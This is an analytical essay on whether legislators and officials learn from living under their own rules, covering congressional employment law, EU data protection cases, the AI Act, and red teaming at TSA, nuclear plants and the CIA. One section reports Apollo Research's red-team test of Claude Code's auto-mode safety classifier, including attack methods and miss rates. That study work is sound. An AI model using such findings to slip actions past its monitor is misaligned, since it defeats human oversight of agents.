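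An institution that must follow its own law may comply, negotiate relief for its own people, or revise the law for everyone. The case for binding legislators to their own laws depends mostly on revision, because it lets other people benefit from what the legislators learn. Legislators might also write a milder law from the start because they expect to live under it, but that would be very hard to detect.

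### The Congressional Accountability Act

Until 1995, most federal employment protections didn't cover people who worked for Congress. The Congressional Accountability Act extended many of them to the legislative branch. *Congressional Accountability Act*, an overview by the Office of Compliance, which first enforced the Act, counts thirteen laws on civil rights, labour, and workplace safety and health. They include the main anti-discrimination laws and the federal laws on family and medical leave, minimum wages, and overtime. The Act covers House and Senate staff and employees of bodies such as the Capitol Police and the Congressional Budget Office.

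Under the Act, members of Congress experience these laws as employers. Suppose a member pays an assistant $25 an hour, and the assistant is entitled to time and a half after 40 hours. A 50-hour week costs $1,375, compared with $1,250 without the overtime law. The extra $125 comes out of the member's office budget and leaves the member's salary unchanged, whereas a shopkeeper who had to pay the same overtime might earn less.

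The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Accountability Act's Employment Discrimination Provisions* (2026) describes how enforcement works when an employee of Congress alleges discrimination. The main differences from private employment are these:

| | Private employer | House or Senate office |
|---|---|---|
| Where a claim usually starts | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or a state equivalent | Office of Congressional Workplace Rights |
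| Punitive damages | Available under some laws | Not available |
| Who pays an award | The employer | A Treasury account, which members must repay in some harassment and retaliation cases |

Employees have 180 days to file a claim with the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, formerly the Office of Compliance. A hearing officer reviews the claim, and if it looks viable, the employee can request a confidential hearing. The decision can be appealed to the office's board and then to a federal court. The employee can also leave this process and sue in a federal district court. Courts and hearing officers follow the same precedents as in cases against other employers, so Congress doesn't get a more lenient reading of the law.

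Keeping the Commission out is defensible, because it belongs to the executive branch and a president could use its investigations to pressure members. Congress's control over regulations is harder to defend, since a private company can lobby against a regulation but can't block it by withholding approval. For example, the office drafts detailed rules on the job rights of people who serve in the military, but they need congressional approval. It last submitted them in 2023, and Congress hadn't acted by May 2026.

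The payment rules also weaken members' incentive to behave well. Members must repay the Treasury for certain awards and settlements when they personally harassed someone or retaliated against a person who complained. The law doesn't require this for other kinds of discrimination, though a recent bill would. The House's own rules go further and forbid its administration committee from approving a discrimination settlement over a member's personal conduct unless the member agrees to repay the money. Since 2018, a House office has also offered House employees legal representation, an advantage most private employees lack.

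Some laws still don't apply to Congress. Twenty years after the Congressional Accountability Act, Government Executive's *Four Key Workplace Laws That Don't Apply to Congress* (2015) listed four important ones. The Act deals with Congress only as a workplace, so it didn't make Congress subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request records from federal agencies. Every two years, the Office of Congressional Workplace Rights must tell Congress which employment law provisions don't cover the legislative branch and whether they should.

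The Act has had some influence on whom later laws cover. When a committee reports on a bill about terms of employment, it is supposed to explain how the bill applies to the legislative branch, or why it doesn't. This duty is easy to satisfy, and either house can change it like any of its other rules. Some discrimination laws passed since 1995 cover congressional staff and use the Act's enforcement system. But the Congressional Research Service identifies no case in which members found a law burdensome as employers and then improved it for everyone else.

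There is good evidence that Congress accepted enforceable duties towards its staff and gave itself special arrangements for enforcing them, but not that the experience led it to revise employment law for the public.

### The health insurance clause

Congress created exchanges where individuals and small businesses could buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act, which became law in 2010. Members of Congress and their staff had previously chosen from the plans available to federal employees, but the Act allowed the government to offer them only plans created under the Act or sold through an exchange.

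No Labels' *How Members of Congress Get Their Health Care* points out that the clause didn't specify whether the government would keep paying part of the premium. Heritage Action, a campaign group opposed to the Act, argues that the clause clearly ended members' employer-sponsored insurance. The group also says that members examined the requirement more closely once their personal interest was at stake.

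The Office of Personnel Management, which runs benefits for federal employees, settled the matter in October 2013. It reasoned in *Federal Employees Health Benefits Program* (2013) that the law already let the government contribute to employees' health plans, and that exchange plans met the legal definition of a health plan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Health Benefits for Members of Congress* (2014), from 1 January 2014 members and designated staff could no longer buy the federal employees' plans while in their jobs. They kept the employer contribution if they enrolled through a small-business exchange, and those eligible to retire could join a federal employees' plan when they retired.

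Whether the ruling was an exemption depends on whom members are compared with. Other federal employees received an employer contribution, as did most Americans with insurance through their jobs. Without it, the clause would in effect have cut the pay of junior staff, who had no vote on the Act. But many exchange customers bought insurance without an employer contribution, and the ruling made members' experience less like theirs.

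In a hypothetical example, a plan costs $800 a month and the government pays 70%, so a member pays $240. If the premium rises by 10%, the member pays $24 more, while someone buying the same plan without help pays $80 more. Both will notice if few doctors accept the plan. Members therefore learn much less about price than they would without the government's contribution, but nearly as much about the quality of the insurance.

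To receive the contribution, members also had to use the small-business exchange in Washington DC, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *How will Members of Congress and designated staff obtain health coverage*. A senator from Texas would have learned nothing from using it about the plans sold in Texas. Members could decline the contribution and get insurance elsewhere, so one who joined a spouse's plan might never have used an exchange.

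This is the clearest example here of relief for insiders. Unlike the exception that let CISA's acting director use ChatGPT, it covered a whole class of people, and the agency published its reasons. But the effect on motive may be similar. Members who worried about losing the contribution had much less reason to reconsider the clause after October 2013 than before. One agency could grant the relief by interpreting existing law, while changing the exchanges for everyone would have taken an act of Congress.

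The members' move to the exchange and the relief are both well documented, but any effect of their experience there on later health law is not. Such an effect would be hard to establish because the parties had been fighting over the Act from the beginning. One approach would be to compare the votes on exchange bills of members of the same party who had exchange insurance and those who did not.

### The European Commission's use of Microsoft 365

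The European Commission proposes EU legislation, including the data protection rules that companies have to follow. The Commission has to follow similar rules under a separate regulation for EU institutions. The independent European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces that regulation. In May 2021, the EDPS began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365.

In March 2024 the supervisor found that the Commission had broken several of the rules. EDPS's *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) explains that the Commission's contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect or for what purposes. The Commission also hadn't worked out which data would go to which countries, so it couldn't know what safeguards were necessary. The supervisor reprimanded the Commission and gave it until 9 December to fix these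 problems and to stop sending data to Microsoft and its partners in countries without an adequacy decision, which is a finding by the Commission that a country protects personal data well enough.

The Commission and Microsoft both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*. The Commission meanwhile worked to comply, sending a report three days before the deadline and further evidence the following July. Four years after the investigation began, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the supervisory authority, accepted in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2025) that the Commission had remedied the infringements.

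The Commission had rewritten its contract with Microsoft to specify which data was covered, for what purposes, and which countries could receive it. Microsoft had moved more of its work into the EU. Some data could still go to particular countries without an adequacy decision, under an exception for important reasons of public interest. The Commission and Microsoft had provided documents showing that these transfers were limited and occasional.

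That exception gave the Commission some relief, since the original order was to suspend all transfers to such countries. But the exception was already in the regulation, and the supervisor, not the Commission, decided that it applied. The evidence of compliance is stronger than in most of the other cases because an independent authority examined it. However, it covers only the provisions in dispute. The EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025) warns that closing the case doesn't confirm compliance with the rest of the regulation.

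The Commission also offered the improved terms to other EU bodies that buy Microsoft 365 under the same agreement. This could help people who had no part in the case, but it improves a contract and leaves the law unchanged. A small company that has to accept a supplier's standard terms is in a much weaker position. If the Commission needed four years to sort out its contract, the rules may be too demanding for such a company, or the Commission may just have been careless.

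In 2023 the Commission adopted an adequacy decision for the United States, which made many transfers there easier to justify, for companies as well as EU institutions. The supervisor's finding of inadequate safeguards for American transfers covers only the period before that decision. Without more evidence, the decision can't be credited to the Commission's having to follow its own rules, because companies had been pressing for a solution since 2020, when the EU's highest court struck down the previous arrangement.

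It is also unclear how much the people who write data law learned from the case. Wiewiórowski addressed his letter to the head of the Commission's IT department, which doesn't draft the EU's data protection rules. An official drafting a new data law in Word would not have noticed the infringement or the fix. Similarly, the people who wrote NIST's password guideline were not the ones who ran its computers.

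### €400 for an internet address

Thomas Bindl, who lives in Germany, discovered another breach after using one of the Commission's websites. In March 2022 he registered for an event through the website of the Conference on the Future of Europe, using the Commission's login page to sign in with Facebook. This sent his IP address, the number that identifies a device on the internet, to Facebook's American parent company, Meta.

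The United States had no adequacy decision at the time, and the Commission had put no other safeguard in place. In January 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, ordered the Commission to pay Bindl the €400 he had asked for. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court orders the Commission to pay damages to a visitor* (2025) says he suffered damage because he was left uncertain about what was happening to his data.

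Bindl lost on other points. He complained that the website had also sent his data to Amazon's servers in the United States. The court found that one connection had gone to a server in Munich, and that Bindl had caused another to go to America through a technical adjustment that made him appear to be there. It also rejected his claim for a further €800 over the Commission's handling of his request for information.

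The award isn't final, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit against European Commission for alleged personal data transfers to third countries* lists the case as under appeal. Bindl appealed on 18 March 2025, and still wants the €800 and a ruling that annuls the transfers (Official Journal of the European Union, *Appeal brought by Mr Thomas Bindl*, 2025). The Commission also appealed, disputing both the test for an unlawful transfer and the finding of damage (Tar, *Misapplied GDPR rules are focus of EU Commission's appeal to top court*, 2025).

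A single €400 claim matters little to the Commission, but if 10,000 people had used the same link and each could claim that amount, the total would be €4 million. The Commission therefore has a financial reason to argue for a narrower definition of damage. EU courts tend to interpret the rules for institutions and companies in similar ways, so a victory for the Commission might also make it harder for people to claim against companies. Critics of self-application fear this kind of change, which would weaken the rules for everyone.

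For now, the case documents a breach and an order to pay. The problem was found by someone who was looking for it. Commission staff were unlikely to notice it by using the website, because they had no need to sign in to their employer's system through Facebook, and the transfer was invisible anyway.

### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, also applies to EU institutions when they build or use AI systems. These include the Commission, which proposed the Act, and the European Parliament and the Council, which adopted it. The Act bans some practices and sets extra requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as certain tools for border control or hiring.

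The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU institutions under the AI Act. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that his office will check the AI systems institutions use and assess certain biometric systems before they come into use. The office remains the institutions' data protection authority, and it must comply with the AI Act itself. Wiewiórowski said it must lead by example, but he didn't name another authority that would enforce the Act against it. The office could also have to check a system it had earlier approved. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) acknowledges that difficulty and promises measures to keep the office's judgements independent.

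There is little evidence yet about compliance. Before the bans took effect in February 2025, the supervisor asked institutions to look for prohibited practices, stop any they found and report back. They reported none, which is encouraging, but they were judging themselves. In a voluntary survey that year, they listed more than 100 AI systems in use or under development. The supervisor expects to oversee hundreds of systems at about 80 bodies, and has said it will need enough staff and money to do so.

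The supervisor has been able to fine institutions since August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 100*. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the limits on these fines, which are far below those for companies.

| | EU institution | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €1.5 million | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Most other breaches | €750,000 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

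For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €700 million, more than 460 times the maximum for the Commission. The legislators wrote this relief for insiders into the law from the start. It has a reasonable justification, because the public pays an institution's fines and a very large fine could disrupt public services. The officials who wrote or broke the rule also don't pay the fine themselves. The Microsoft case suggests that orders and publicity can work without a fine, although the supervisor in that case had also threatened to cut off some of the data that the Commission's software relied on.

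Legislators have already begun revising the Act for everyone. Eunews reports that the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. Standalone systems would have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products until 2 August 2028. Wiewiórowski said he couldn't be happy about the delay but recognised that some changes were necessary. In his remarks, he did not connect the delay with the institutions' own trouble in complying, and companies faced the same deadlines.

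Recruitment may be the best place to look for such a connection in future. The survey found that hiring and employment was one of the two areas with the most high-risk systems, and companies use AI for this too. EU officials who run these systems will learn how much work the requirements take. But the harm from a badly designed requirement will fall mostly on rejected applicants, who won't be there to tell the officials about it.

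## Red teams and rotating policy authors through them

Submitting invented applications to an EU hiring system can show which good applicants it wrongly rejects. Red teams look for failures in much the same way, though they usually play someone hostile, such as a thief or a saboteur.

A red team sees far more misses than someone who just works under a control. The developer in the first worked example would encounter about one miss in a working year, although the control let through 20% of dangerous actions. A colleague who spent an afternoon trying 50 dangerous actions in a harmless test environment would see about ten. The colleague would learn nothing about false blocks, because the control should have blocked all 50.

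Rotation would give one person experience in both red teaming and writing rules. A policy author could spend a period on the red team and then return to writing rules, or a red team member could move into a policy job.

### The red-team cycle

A complete exercise has five steps:

1. The team chooses a target and agrees with the organisation what counts as a successful attack.
2. It attacks under conditions close to real use, preferably without warning the people who operate the control.
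3. It reports which attacks worked and how much harm they could have done.
4. Somebody with authority over the control fixes it, or decides to accept the risk.
5. The team tests the control again, with attacks that the people who fixed it haven't seen.

A leak can easily spoil the last step. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, observed three mock attacks on nuclear power plants for a 2006 review. In one, someone failed to protect the attack plan, and the guards may have done better because they knew what was coming.

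Red-team results are also a poor measure of how often a control fails in ordinary use. Attackers pick the attacks they expect to work, so the results only show which failures are possible.

### Apollo Research's test of auto mode

Auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks Claude Code's actions, went through this cycle before it became the default. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise as a pilot, and Anthropic says it took two weeks. Apollo's researchers inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic's engineers responded mainly by giving the second model more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public or private.

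Apollo then tested auto mode on a second set of attacks, which Anthropic never had access to. Auto mode now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure alone couldn't show that auto mode had become better at catching new attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that auto mode at first missed 60 of the 500 attacks in each set. If the engineers had simply written a rule against every attack Apollo showed them, auto mode would have missed none in the shared set and still missed 60 in the other. The combined miss rate would have been 6%, which looks better than the real result, but a new attacker would have been as likely to succeed as before.

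The held-out set rules this out. On the same invented numbers, auto mode would still miss about 30 of the 60 held-out attacks it had missed before, plus about nine of the 440 it had caught, for a total of 39 in 500. That is 7.8%, close to the overall 7%, so the changes seem to have worked almost as well on unfamiliar attacks as on familiar ones. The nine new misses show why it is useful to repeat the attacks that failed the first time, since a fix can open a new gap.

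Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate doesn't apply to real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate on real traffic could still be higher, since the classifier had earlier missed 17% of 52 real incidents.

Neither company reports how the changes affected false blocks, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score perfectly against Apollo. Anthropic's employees would probably notice if the classifier became much stricter. Both companies also had reasons to report a success. Anthropic was about to make auto mode the default, and Apollo sells a monitoring product and was inviting other developers to commission similar tests.

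Apollo's researchers were outsiders who hadn't written any of auto mode's rules, and Anthropic's engineers learned about the attacks from a report, so this wasn't rotation. The report was apparently enough, because Apollo says Anthropic implemented its recommendations.

But the tests also left Apollo with questions that no attacker can settle. Should a monitor intervene when an agent makes a risky change, or wait until the agent runs or publishes it? What counts as a user's permission during a task that lasts for days? Where may information go, and how much should the monitor see? These are decisions for a policy author, who would probably make them better after seeing a few dozen attacks succeed. Apollo plans to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new monitor or the models become riskier, which would give policy authors regular chances to take part.

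### Covert tests at US airports

Officials who write airport security rules presumably fly too, but because they don't carry weapons, they don't find out whether the checkpoint would stop one.

In 2015 the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general's office sent undercover testers with banned weapons or mock explosives through Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. The screeners failed 67 of 70 tests, as Fishel, Thomas and colleagues first reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (2015). Government officials confirmed the figure, according to CNN's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015).

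Seventy tests is a small sample for a whole country, but if they were representative, the true failure rate was probably at least 88%. The testers didn't need unusual skill. The inspector general, John Roth, described them as auditors "with no specialized training or skill" (quoted in Naylor, 2015).

In written testimony that November, Roth (2015) said the technology, procedures and screeners had all failed, and that the results were consistent across every airport. He wasn't surprised, because earlier tests had gone badly too, including one of checked baggage in September 2014. The problem may be older than TSA. CFR's *Red Team*, a guide to Micah Zenko's book, lists covert airport tests before the 11 September 2001 attacks among examples of red teams that organisations misapplied or failed to use.

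TSA also tests itself, and in 2015 it created a process for addressing system-wide weaknesses. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) examined what happened to nine weaknesses that TSA's Inspection office had found through covert tests and submitted to this process. Only three directly concerned passenger and bag screening.

| Position in September 2018 | Number |
|---|---|
| Closed, after the office concerned changed its own policy | 1 |
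| Had an office in charge, with a fix under way | 3 |
| Had an office in charge, but no fix under way | 2 |
| Had waited 4, 5 and 7 months for an office to take charge | 3 |
| Closed through the new process | 0 |

The last three were assigned a responsible office that month. The following June, GAO told Congress that TSA still hadn't closed any of the nine through the process.

TSA's testers had done their job, so the failure came between the third and fourth steps of the cycle. Nobody had to take charge of a weakness by a set date. The office responsible for enforcing deadlines hadn't set any, and TSA hadn't decided who should step in when work stalled. Two fixes fell more than two years behind, partly because people changed jobs. TSA officials argued, reasonably, that some problems needed new technology and the cooperation of several offices. GAO replied that managers could allow more time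 for difficult problems and still set a date.

The Inspection office could suggest temporary measures, but it wasn't responsible for any fix that TSA adopted. Before 2015 it also lacked the authority to make other offices help. The people who had seen the attacks succeed therefore couldn't change the rules themselves and depended on colleagues who had other work to do.

Another part of TSA did turn test results into policy. In early 2016 the Security Operations office analysed several sets of covert tests, including the inspector general's, and tried out new screening procedures at some airports. For example, passengers had to take electronics larger than a phone out of their bags to give screeners a clearer X-ray image. Detection improved in the trial, and TSA introduced the procedures nationwide. They inconvenienced millions of passengers, and a policy author who knew the checkpoint only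 as a passenger would have had little reason to propose them.

Security Operations could act on what it found because it helped run the screening, but this also made its tests less trustworthy. Local TSA staff carried out many of them, and GAO noted that a test coordinator's presence at the checkpoint may have warned the screeners. TSA later concluded that the results weren't reliable enough for national analysis, and in 2020 it began using specially trained teams and standard test items instead. The Inspection office's tests were better, but it had less power to act on the results.

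TSA has since corrected its written procedures. According to GAO, a committee must now assign each weakness to an office and set out a plan within 60 days. TSA reviews progress every quarter, and missed deadlines go to a group that includes the head of the agency. GAO closed all nine of its recommendations as implemented, which shows that TSA adopted the procedures GAO had asked for, but not how many weaknesses it has fixed since.

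A more recent case suggests that procedures aren't enough. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the inspector general finished another classified red-team audit in November 2025. The department had restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, so TSA's leaders could hardly put an office in charge of fixing the problem. In March 2026 the inspector general was still waiting for a reply, and the recommendations were officially "open and unresolved". Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary until that month, had told lawmakers that the department had carried out all of them, but the inspector general had received no evidence of this.

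The investigators had asked whether the scanners could detect enough to support a 2025 rule that let passengers keep their shoes on. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth demanded that TSA reverse the rule, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The rule may still be worth keeping because it saves many people a little time, but weighing that benefit against the risk requires the investigators' finding, which TSA's leaders couldn't see.

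### Guards who attack other nuclear plants

Rotation would put some of the people who write procedures alongside people who have seen those procedures fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once planned something similar for the guards at nuclear power plants. The NRC tests plants with mock attacks, in which a team tries to reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe and the plant's guards try to stop them. Before 2001, the attackers were often guards from other plants, police officers, or guards from the plant being tested.

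After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tried out harder exercises and found that some of these attackers weren't good enough. *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2006) recounts that the agency's staff compared several remedies and preferred a shared team of guards from across the industry. Each guard would serve for two or three years, then return to train the guards at their own plant. The staff considered this training the plan's most important benefit. A shared team would also make the attacks more consistent across plants.

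The manager who drew up the plan had in mind the nuclear industry's existing practice of lending staff to its own inspection body for two years at a time, which he thought had worked very well.

Plant owners objected that a single team would become too skilled. The NRC requires plants to withstand an attack of a defined strength, and a team that practised for years might exceed it. The objection has some merit, even if it sounds self-serving, because a plant that loses to an unrealistically good team hasn't necessarily broken the rule. Rotation limits the problem by replacing people, though the team loses some skill. If a guard needs six months to become a convincing attacker, training takes up a quarter of a two-year posting and a sixth of a three-year one.

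The team's independence was harder to protect. In 2004 the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, hired Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to provide the team. Critics pointed out that Wackenhut's attackers could go easy on its guards. The manager who drew up the plan hadn't considered that a security company might get the job.

Zimmerman (2004), who ran the NRC's security office, told critics that the team's manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that members would also come from competitors' sites, and that nobody would attack their own plant. The NRC would also design the exercises and judge the results. Zimmerman also saw an advantage in using insiders, since people who knew plant layouts should make better attackers.

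The inspector general thought these steps reasonable but concluded that they couldn't guarantee complete separation. They were voluntary, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. The trade body could check the team's membership from a list, but had to rely on the chief executive's account of who reported to whom.

By 1998 the mock attackers had won at 27 of the 57 plants tested, according to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. Now about 5% to 10% of plants fail each year. Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has long criticised the NRC, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the improvement. But the NRC also made plants strengthen their defences, train guards better and face mock attacks every three years instead of every eight, so the figures can't show how much the shared team helped, let alone the guards who returned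 to their plants.

The NRC is now giving up some of its independence. In April 2026 its commissioners decided that plants will run the exercises themselves by 2028 while the NRC observes (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026). Lyman argues that this gives plants too many opportunities to arrange exercises they can win.

### What rotation might do for policy authors

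Rotation at the CIA is even harder to evaluate. The agency's Red Cell challenges other analysts' conclusions instead of attacking controls. In WORLD's *Red Cell insider*, a former member describes three years there as liberating. The CIA's director had asked for the "loose cannons and the wild thinkers", so members probably thought differently from their colleagues before they joined. Someone who returns from such a team may also struggle to persuade the people who stayed behind. Even General Jim Amos, who led the US Marine Corps, met persistent resistance when he tried to introduce red teaming there, according to a War on the Rocks review of Zenko's book.

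None of these cases isolates the effect of rotation, and the guards and analysts weren't policy authors, so the case for rotating authors rests mostly on reasoning. An author who has watched a rule fail should remember the failure better than if they had read about it in a report, and has the authority to change the rule on returning. That authority would have helped at TSA, where findings waited months for somebody to take charge of them.

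The loss of skill may matter less for authors than for guards. Auditors without special training got past the checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, so the people who wrote the procedures probably could have too. An author might achieve little alone against a stronger control, but could still learn by working beside professional attackers. A two-week rotation, the length of Apollo's test, would take much less staff time than a two-year one.

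Independence is a bigger difficulty. Authors may not try very hard to find flaws in their own work, and they are likely to miss the same things when attacking it that they missed when writing it. One possible answer is to follow the nuclear industry's rule against attacking one's own plant and have authors attack controls that somebody else wrote. They would learn less about their own rules, but they would see how a control that looks sound to its author can fail.

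Authors who attack their own controls know every attack they took part in when they fix those controls, so those attacks can't show whether the fix works on unfamiliar ones. Someone else has to prepare a held-out set of attacks for the final test and keep it from the authors.
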